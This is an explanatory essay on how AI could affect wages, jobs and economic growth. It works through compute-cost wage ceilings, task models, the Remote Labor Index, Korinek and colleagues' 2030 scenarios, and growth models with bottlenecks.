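Suppose a machine does bookkeeping five times as fast as a person and designs drugs fifty times as fast. Customers will pay $40 for the bookkeeping that a person does in an hour. At first the number of machines is fixed, and drug companies bid $500 an hour for all of them. A machine needs twelve minutes to do an hour's worth of human bookkeeping, and twelve minutes of machine time costs $100. No customer will pay that much, so bookkeepers keep their jobs and, if employers compete for them, earn $40 an hour.

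Now suppose that anyone can supply another machine-hour for $10, counting chips, buildings and electricity. As long as machines rent for more than $10 an hour, investors build more of them. The new machines take on less and less valuable work, and the rent falls until it reaches $10. Twelve minutes of machine time then costs $2. A bookkeeper who asks for $3 loses the customer, so the wage cannot stay above $2. The bookkeeper would earn even less in drug design, where the ceiling is 20 cents.

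| | Fixed compute | Compute at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a machine-hour | $500 | $10 |
| Machine cost of one human hour of bookkeeping | $100 | $2 |
| Bookkeeper's hourly wage | $40 | $2 |
| Machine time that an hour's pay buys | 4.8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Hours of work needed to pay $1,000 in rent | 25 | 500 |

The bookkeeper has the same comparative advantage in both columns. Bookkeeping is the best use of that person's time whether the wage is $40 or $2.

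In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) derives the wage ceiling for a whole economy. Once AI can do every kind of work and compute is abundant, a wage can be no higher than the value of the compute needed to replicate the worker. Restrepo also explains why machines would end up doing some of every essential kind of work, rather than specializing and leaving the rest to people as a simple reading of Ricardo suggests. A growing economy needs more and more of each essential kind, and a fixed number of people cannot supply it.

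A $2 wage need not mean poverty, because an hour's pay now buys more machine time, and so more of whatever machines produce. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In the proof, a few workers hypothetically move to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they used to. If their work were worth more there, they would already be there in a competitive economy.

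This proof fails once land is included, as Restrepo acknowledges, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. As the last row of the table shows, a full-time job at $2 an hour would not cover rent if it stayed at $1,000 a month.

Optimists doubt that compute will get so cheap. Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But computing has become cheaper for decades despite rising factory costs, because each new factory produces so much more. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, from May 2026, argues that chips are close to their physical limits, since shrinking transistor gates to the width of a carbon atom would improve density only about 140-fold. If the price of compute fell by even that much, the $100 ceiling in the first column would drop to 71 cents. Better software could lower it further. Econlib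 itself reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024.

### Wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can replace people in all work.

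Barnett treats such AIs as an enormous addition to the labor force. In his equation, output is A × L^a × K^b, where A is technology, L is labor (human and artificial), K is capital such as factories and roads, and a and b measure how much each input matters. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.35, and the remaining 0.05 is the share of land, whose supply is fixed. If AI multiplies the labor force by 100 while capital stays the same, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also grows 100-fold, they fall by only about 21 percent. If both grow a millionfold, wages fall only by half, and doubling A would offset that loss.

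So the result depends on whether capital and technology keep pace with the number of AI workers. Barnett thinks they may for many years, and that wages could even rise. He is pessimistic about the long run because invention has limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress has to slow eventually. This is a good argument about the very distant future, but it gives little support to a forecast for the next hundred years unless AI makes most of the possible inventions in that time.

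If all workers were human, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because some workers would starve and the resulting scarcity of labor would push wages back up. AI workers remove that floor, since wages could fall to the cost of running a machine.

Philip Trammell, an economist who works on automation, arrived at similar conditions in February 2025. He argued that full automation is certain to lower wages only if machines substitute almost perfectly for people and doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output. He considers the second effect weak at present because natural resources account for a small share of income. Even without it, wages could fall if investors moved money from tools that help people into machines that operate without them.

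Smith accepts that his argument could fail if people and AI need the same scarce resources. People don't need compute, but they need energy, and the owners of AI might bid up energy prices until others could not afford fuel or food. He expects governments to prevent this. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he added that readers could take it as an argument for some limit on the land and energy that data centers use.

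### Horses and tractors

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but machines replaced them. The economist Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate, warned for years that the same might happen to workers. In a 1982 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he argued that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because machines, having replaced muscle, were taking over the functions of the human nervous system. In another passage, quoted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he predicted that the role of humans in production would diminish just as the role of horses was "first diminished and then eliminated by the introduction of tractors."

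Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to show how misleading productivity figures can be. As farmers replaced horses with tractors, the harvest per remaining horse rose, so by the usual measure horses became more productive until they disappeared. He thought a drastic wage cut would only delay the replacement of workers while machines kept improving.

His forecast failed for at least four decades. US unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since. But *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that forecasts of the horse's decline also failed for a long time. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. They also created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.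 The data available in 1900 would have strongly supported optimism about horses, but by 1960 the US horse population was 85 percent below its peak.

The essay's example shows why comparative advantage did not help horses. A horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse's comparative advantage is in plowing. On a farm with three acres to plow, the tractor can do all the plowing and still haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor can haul 30. The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day to the farmer, who will get rid of it if its upkeep costs more than that hauling is worth.

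The economic historian Gregory Clark makes the same point in a passage that The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* reproduces. He writes that there was always a wage at which England's 3.25 million working horses could have stayed employed, but it "did not pay for their feed". Cheaper goods did not keep the horses employed either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed stables and the farmer's time.

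*You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) answers that the comparison with horses skips several steps. Like McCulloch, Albrecht expects customers to spend the money they save on other things. Human labor would become worthless only if no spending went to human workers anywhere in a supply chain. This makes it hard to argue that people will have no work at all, but it doesn't rule out low wages, since Clark's horses could also have found work at some price.

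### Hanson's model

Robin Hanson's *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001) models an economy in which machines raise wages for a long time and then lower them. The economy has many jobs, and doing any one of them better makes the others more valuable. A person or a computer can do each job, but people have a bigger advantage in some jobs than in others. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best. As they get cheaper, the economy grows and the jobs that people still do become more valuable, so wages rise.

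As computers get cheaper, they also take over more jobs. Once they do most jobs, further price drops mainly make them cheaper competitors to human workers. Investors buy machines until a machine's earnings barely cover its cost, and people who do the same work can earn no more than the machine. Wages then fall about as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumes these prices halve every two years, which would cut a $40 wage to $1.25 in ten years.

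Computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. This assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, and that output per person grows by 22 percent a year.

In this model, wages rise before they fall, so two centuries of rising wages are not evidence against it. This also makes the model hard to test until it is too late for the result to be useful. Hanson also leaves out new kinds of jobs, but these would help keep wages up only if machines could not do them cheaply, because Hendrickson's rule applies to new and old tasks alike.

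### Human service and other income

If customers specifically want a human, such as a live musician or a human carer, compute cannot replace the worker, and the ceiling on the wage disappears. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this the relational sector and expects spending to shift toward it as people get richer. Albrecht cites experiments in which learning that others could not have an artwork raised its value to buyers by 44 percent if a human had made it, but by only 21 percent if an AI had. Restrepo is less sure that this preference for humans would last, and asks who would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman team were available at any hour.

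Trammell also doubts that demand for human services will hold up the labor share. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), he argues, according to Albrecht's summary, that AI will keep inventing new things to buy, and that these will reduce the share of spending that goes to human work even if people never stop liking it. Similarly, Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market, but its original drink now has less than a fifth because there are so many others to choose from.

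Albrecht replies with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. If only 15 percent of spending goes to goods and services in which human labor makes up at least 30 percent of the cost, the labor share is still at least 4.5 percent. He chose both figures as illustrations, not forecasts. If the labor share fell from 60 percent to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total wages the same. Many people might also crowd into the remaining human jobs and drive down pay there, as happened in handloom weaving.

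People can also receive income from capital. In Hanson's model, they can grow richer while wages collapse if they keep a constant share of the capital. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company's business is automating everything, make this central to their case for doing so in *Life after work*. They expect most people to live well on investments, rent and government transfers. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions from the age of 50.

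The comparison with Qatar also shows that the plan depends on people having a claim on the state. Qatari citizens live well because they have one, while the migrants who do most of the work are not eligible for most of the state's benefits. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might starve, and they call the risk small only for citizens of rich democracies. Leontief also put his hope in politics. He wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote, and he wanted shorter working hours and income support.

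### What the theorem guarantees

Betty cannot lose by trading with Adam, because she can always refuse and eat what she grows. However productive he becomes, she can do something that is worth his while to buy. Comparative advantage guarantees this as long as Adam buys her bananas rather than taking them, but it does not guarantee that she earns enough to live on. If she needs 25 carrots a day to live and her bananas bring in 20, she still goes hungry even though she has a job and gains from trade.

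Her right to refuse is also worth something only while she has a garden. If she rents it and land limits Adam's output, he can outbid her for it, because he would get far more from it than she does. If she owns it, she can lease it to him and live on the rent.

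## Which tasks AI replaces: the labor economists' models

Comparative advantage explains why people would keep some tasks, but not how many they would keep or what would happen to wages across the economy. Labor economists study these questions with the task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. The field took decades to develop this model. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* lists four frameworks that David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, distinguishes: a race between education and technology, a model in which computers reduce middle-skill work, a race between automation and new tasks, and the present "era of Artificial Intelligence uncertainty". Most of the tools economists now apply to AI come from the third framework.

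### An economy with ten tasks

Joseph Zeira published an early version of the task model in 1998, and Acemoglu and Restrepo later extended it. In the model, firms assign tasks by the cost rule that Hendrickson used, and the rest of the model calculates the effects of those assignments.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, and buyers always spend a tenth of their money on each, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. People work 60 hours and do six of the tasks. Machines run for 40 hours and do the other four. Output is worth $100, every hour of human or machine work earns $1, and labor's share of income is 60 percent. Then someone invents an AI that does one of the six human tasks twice as fast as a person.

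| | Before | After, with the same machines | After, with new machines at the old rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people do | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine-hours | 40 | 40 | 69 |
| Output | $100 | $105 | $138 |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Pay for an hour of human work | $1.00 | $0.88 | $1.15 |

The labor share falls because people now do five of the ten tasks. Economists call this the displacement effect. If output had stayed at $100, an hour's pay would have dropped from $1 to 83 cents. A productivity effect pushes pay back up. The AI makes the economy richer, so buyers spend more on the five tasks that people still do, and employers bid up wages for them. In the middle column, this raises pay by only about 4 cents, because the economy has to spread the same 40 machine-hours over five tasks. The AI would have to be 7.6 times as fast as a person to bring pay back to $1.

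In the last column, investors keep building machines until an hour of machine time earns $1 again. Pay then rises by 15 percent, although the labor share is still 50 percent. The same invention can cut wages or raise them, depending on how easily the economy can add machines. Wages are most at risk when investors add machines slowly and the automation is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so", meaning that the machine is barely better than the worker it replaces.

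Nobody is unemployed in this example, because pay adjusts until employers want all 60 hours. If pay adjusts slowly, displacement reduces employment as well as wages, and the productivity effect creates jobs in the tasks that people keep. The productivity effect does not change the labor share when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. When the elasticity is below one, making tasks gross complements, the productivity effect raises the share back up a little.

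A third force, the reinstatement effect, comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage. If a new human task replaces an old machine task, people again do six of the ten tasks. The new task raises wages, employment and the labor share. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe automation as "first-order bad, second-order okay" for labor, and the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good.

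Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but that from 1987 to 2017 only about one new task appeared for every two that machines took over. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* adds that new work tends to pay a premium because few people have the expertise for it yet. It also reports that factories built during the Second World War seem to have moved local workers into better-paid jobs of this kind. Still, AI may not bring enough new tasks. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asks where they will come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet".

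### Which part of a job disappears

The basic task model treats accounting clerks and inventory clerks alike, because computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks no longer had to record every transaction or reconcile bank statements by hand, and inventory clerks no longer had to compile inventories or compute prices. Yet employment and pay in the two jobs then diverged. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. The number of stock and inventory clerks almost tripled, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, but their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

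Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain the difference with two assumptions. Workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise, but none above it. A job is also a bundle of tasks, and the worker must do all the ones that machines don't. When computers took over basic bookkeeping, accounting clerks were left with problem-solving that fewer people could do, so pay rose and the occupation shrank. When computers took over inventory clerks' calculations, the remaining work was mostly counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

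To test this on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary of official task descriptions rather than by their own opinion of each job. They counted a word as a sign of expertise if people rarely use it and it belongs mostly to one field. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Relative to the rest of the economy, occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose jobs, while those that lost expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain jobs. The number of tasks also mattered separately, since occupations that lost tasks shrank regardless of how much expertise those tasks required.

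Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have fallen because firms need only so much bookkeeping, and fewer clerks are needed to do it as each gets more done. If expertise is the barrier, people planning a career can get into the better-paid job through training, but if demand has run out, some trained clerks will lose their jobs too.

Applied to AI, the argument means that the effect on pay depends on which parts of a job AI does, as well as how much of it. An AI that only writes up a doctor's notes leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, whose time becomes more valuable. If AI instead made the diagnosis and left someone to draw blood and explain the result, people with less training could do the work, which would push pay down. Both cases assume that a person still has to do the rest of the job, and expertise does not protect workers if AI can do all of it.

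### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

In 2024, Acemoglu used the task model to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* relies on Hulten's theorem (1978), under which total factor productivity rises, when a task becomes cheaper, by roughly the percentage saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of output.

Acemoglu started from ratings of job tasks by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that AI could affect 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had found that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the work that computer vision could do. Acemoglu applied that fraction to AI in general, which reduced the share of tasks to 4.6 percent. He then averaged the results of experiments on professional writing and customer support and found that AI cut labor costs by 27 percent. Because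 labor makes up slightly more than half of the cost of the affected tasks, he estimated a total saving of 14.4 percent on them.

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Higher productivity also attracts investment, and MIT reports his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested AI on easy tasks. He calls a task easy if it has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result, as in transcribing a recording. Diagnosing a cough has neither, so an AI can only learn to imitate what doctors usually do. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies transformative AI, rejects this division. He sees difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI becoming able to do harder and harder tasks.

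AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces much of the gap between the two economists' forecasts to this point. It compares 0.71 percent, from an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper, with growth of 18 percent a year in one of Korinek's scenarios, and calls the difference 25-fold. The actual difference is much larger, because the 0.71 percent is a total for ten years. At 18 percent a year, output would grow more than fivefold in that time.

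Acemoglu's multiplication is correct, but the inputs are out of date. The 23 percent came from a study of vision systems that firms would have to build or adapt for particular jobs, so it is a poor guide to a general model that a firm can rent by the minute. The 27 percent came from AI that helped a person work faster, which made it reasonable for the chatbots of 2023 but too low for an agent that delivers the finished work.

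### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can deliver finished work. It uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields including architecture, video, product design, game development and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. The agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

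The best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, the top score was about 16 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for that model. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent.

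These results are evidence against a sharp division between easy and hard tasks. Mazeika and colleagues first tried to grade projects with detailed checklists, but stopped because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Such work is hard by Acemoglu's definition because it has no simple measure of success, yet an AI now does a good deal of it. The results are much weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, because the index leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of the projects.

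The automation rate also gives every project equal weight, regardless of its price. The median project cost $200 and the average $633, so the cheaper half of the projects accounts for at most 16 percent of their total value. If agents succeed mostly at cheap projects, an automation rate of 41.3 percent could represent a far smaller share of spending. Mazeika and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, "autoflation", which applies the task model on a small scale. It values each project at the human's price or the cost of an AI that succeeds, whichever is lower, and then calculates how much the total price of all the projects has fallen.

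The index cannot simply replace the 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's calculation. Its top score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, and sixteen times 4.6 percent would be about three-quarters of the economy, more than all office and professional work combined. But the increase does suggest that both of his factors have grown. The table below uses his formula with different inputs. The last column assumes that an agent does the work outright for a tenth of the labor cost, which saves 48 percent of the total cost if labor's share stays the same.

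| Share of output affected | Productivity gain if AI saves 14.4% | Productivity gain if AI saves 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.66% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 19% |

A gain of 19 percent would be enormous, but the formula is an approximation that gets less accurate as the savings grow. It also counts only the work for which firms use AI, so an agent that could do 40 percent of the work adds nothing where nobody has deployed it. Hospitals and insurers may take years to change their procedures, even though a model can improve in a month.

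### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues put the rival forecasts into one task model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published in September 2026. The model separates the share of tasks that AI can affect from the share of that work for which people use it. The researchers estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for 10 percent of that work, or only 1.4 percent of all work.

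They calculate the productivity gain much as Acemoglu did. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by 2030, and people use it for 40 percent of that work. Using it lowers the cost of the work by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to raising productivity by 57 percent. Labor tasks make up 60 percent of output.

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Productivity is therefore about 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The same multiplication gives 0.7 percent for their modest scenario, almost exactly Acemoglu's ten-year figure, although they expect it by 2030. The calculation also shows why a jump in capabilities may barely affect national statistics. If AI could affect half of all tasks tomorrow but people still used it for only a tenth of that work, productivity would rise by about 1.4 percent.

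The rest of the model determines who gets the gains. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which makes tasks gross complements, so workers benefit somewhat when AI makes other tasks cheaper. They note that estimates fall on both sides of one. If the value were above one, the same change would reduce labor's share of income further.

They divide jobs into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4 percent of American workers, and AI affects only these. Displaced workers have to look for jobs in the other group, which includes builders, cooks and drivers, but changing groups is difficult. In normal times, a month of searching in the other group is worth only 17 percent as much as a month in one's own. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one,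 reasoning that managers and professionals rarely make such moves and that many people would be attempting them at once.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
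| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
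| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because GDP rises by a third but their share of income falls by a quarter. The owners of capital get nearly all of the gain. Cognitive occupations earn 31 percent less in total, and other occupations gain about as much as the cognitive ones lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers would restore their incomes and still leave everyone else better off. That is close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, and they add that compensation on this scale after technological change would be unprecedented.

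They give no probabilities for the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time on a task that suited it, while 49 percent thought it would save at least half the time.

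Two of the model's settings matter about as much as the AI itself. One is how quickly the economy can add capital, as in the ten-task example. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 30 percent higher than it would be without AI if investors supply any amount of capital at the old return, but 9 percent lower if the supply of capital responds only weakly. Korinek and colleagues chose a value between these, closer to the optimistic one, because companies can build data centers in a year or two and raise the money worldwide.

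The other setting is how fast pay adjusts. In the main version, cognitive workers' wages move half of the way each year toward the level at which all of them would be employed. If pay adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, their wages would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed. Austrians who blame lasting unemployment on rigid wages would be right in this model, but many office workers might not consider themselves better off if flexible wages meant such a large pay cut.

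### Robots, spending and research

The large raises outside cognitive work depend on AI not taking over that work too. Korinek and colleagues do not model rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. If robots could build houses and drive trucks, displaced office workers would be looking for jobs in occupations that were shrinking too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on one test of robot control in simulation, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Controlling a robot is much easier in simulation than on a building site, but the assumption that robotics will not advance rapidly by 2030 looks less safe than it did a year ago.

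The model also leaves out shortfalls in demand. A family that loses its main salary spends less, so a waiter or a decorator can lose their job and then spend less too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral. Such a spiral would do the most damage in the extreme scenario, where other occupations have to expand quickly enough to absorb office workers. The model also understates the losses of people who change occupations, because an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Since everyone within a group earns the same, the model cannot show Autor and Thompson's winners and losers.

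The scenarios also leave out catastrophic risk, politics and financial crises. So even in the extreme one, AI does almost half of all cognitive work and stays under human control, and the growth rate doesn't depend on how likely people are to lose that control.

The model leaves out research that automates more tasks, which is the omission most likely to make its growth figures too low. New ideas in the model only make people more productive, so AI cannot speed up its own spread through the economy. Physical tasks, such as running laboratory equipment, also hold research back. As a result, even the extreme scenario raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, a figure Korinek and colleagues consider a likely lower bound.

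## Bottlenecks, ideas and the speed of growth

Growth economists disagree most about AI that speeds up research, which Korinek and colleagues left out of their scenarios. In June 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, debated the question in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. That means about 20 percent a year, which would fit some ninety years of ordinary progress into ten. Besiroglu gave this a 65 percent chance if AI comes to do most of the work that people do now, while Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

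They agreed on what the standard models imply, but not on how far to trust them. The steady American growth of about 2 percent a year that Cochrane pointed to goes back 150 years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones raises the gloomy possibility that the great inventions only kept this growth from slowing down, and that AI will do the same for a while longer.

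### Where new ideas come from

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is the research input (such as scientists and laboratories), Q is the existing stock of ideas, and q is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research adds, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if discoveries make later discoveries easier, and negative if people find the easiest ideas first.

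Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, built a detailed forecast on this equation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They set λ at 1 and φ at −2, so dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas as q × R/Q³. Each time the stock doubles, research input has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

In the semi-endogenous theory of growth, growth comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the research input grows, and therefore on population growth. If the number of researchers stayed constant, they would keep making discoveries, but growth would slow toward zero.

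AI could change this because companies can build more of it. Better ideas raise output, and some of that output pays for more machine researchers. If research quadruples each time the stock of ideas doubles, the growth rate of ideas still halves. If research increases eightfold, the growth rate holds steady, and if it increases sixteenfold, the growth rate doubles. So automating research leads to an explosion only if research grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

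Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In the first, the growth rate rises forever without limit. In the second, it rises so fast that output becomes infinite on a particular date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something missing from the equations must stop the acceleration by that date.

Not every growth economist accepts the semi-endogenous theory. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains that under this theory, even partial automation of production and research makes growth accelerate in this way if it goes far enough. The rival second-wave theory holds that a bigger economy also has more products to improve, which spreads research more thinly. Growth then depends more on the share of resources that goes to research than on the total amount of those resources, so adding many machine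 researchers would speed it up less.

### Weak links

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when machines take over research one task at a time. In Clancy's sketch of their model, inventors have to complete every task, and each task takes 1 percent more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. Machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks. Those tasks get about 1 percent more workers, which offsets the extra difficulty, so growth stays at 2 percent. Growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task. Charles Jones considers an explosion theoretically possible in the second case.

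Weak links are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit the output of the whole economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) connects the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

How much bottlenecks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then one divided by the average of 1/x across all tasks, where x is the amount of each task done. At first, people do one unit of every task, so output is 1. If machines then take over half of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them at no cost, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks, so the average falls to 0.5 and output rises to 2.

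If the displaced workers move into the other half of the tasks, people do two units of each. The average falls to 0.25, and output rises to 4.

| Tasks that machines do for free | Elasticity 0.5, displaced workers idle | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, displaced workers idle | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
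| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The table supports both sides. Automating half of all tasks with unlimited free machines adds surprisingly little to output, but automating the last few percent adds more than all the others together. Clancy's sketch is harsher than any case in the table because he assumes that each task is useless without the rest, an elasticity of zero. Under that assumption, output only doubles when machines take over half of the tasks, even after everyone has retrained.

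Besiroglu expected there to be enough computing power to automate 90 percent of tasks no more than a few decades after there was enough to automate the first 20 percent. If that takes thirty years, and the machines are again free and unlimited, automation alone adds about 15 percent a year to growth at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 percent at 0.3, and 7 percent at zero. All of these would be extraordinary by historical standards, but none meets the debate's definition of explosive growth.

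Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to today's economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and making it unlimited and free would raise GDP by less than 1 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 2 percent at 0.5. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Making that work unlimited and free would raise GDP by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

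These figures assume that nothing else changes, so the displaced office workers remain out of work. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 for their forecasts, taken from a survey of research on how easily capital replaces labor. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because the estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also point to computers, whose chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of business income that goes to computers rose only to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs,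 that share should have kept rising.

This is good evidence about machines that did some tasks while people did the rest, but weaker evidence about AI that can also learn the neighboring tasks, because the number of tasks left to people would matter more than the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti needed a measure of past automation to calibrate their model, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. Its answers imply that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They calculate from these figures that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs.

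A firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch brings almost no gain at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year.

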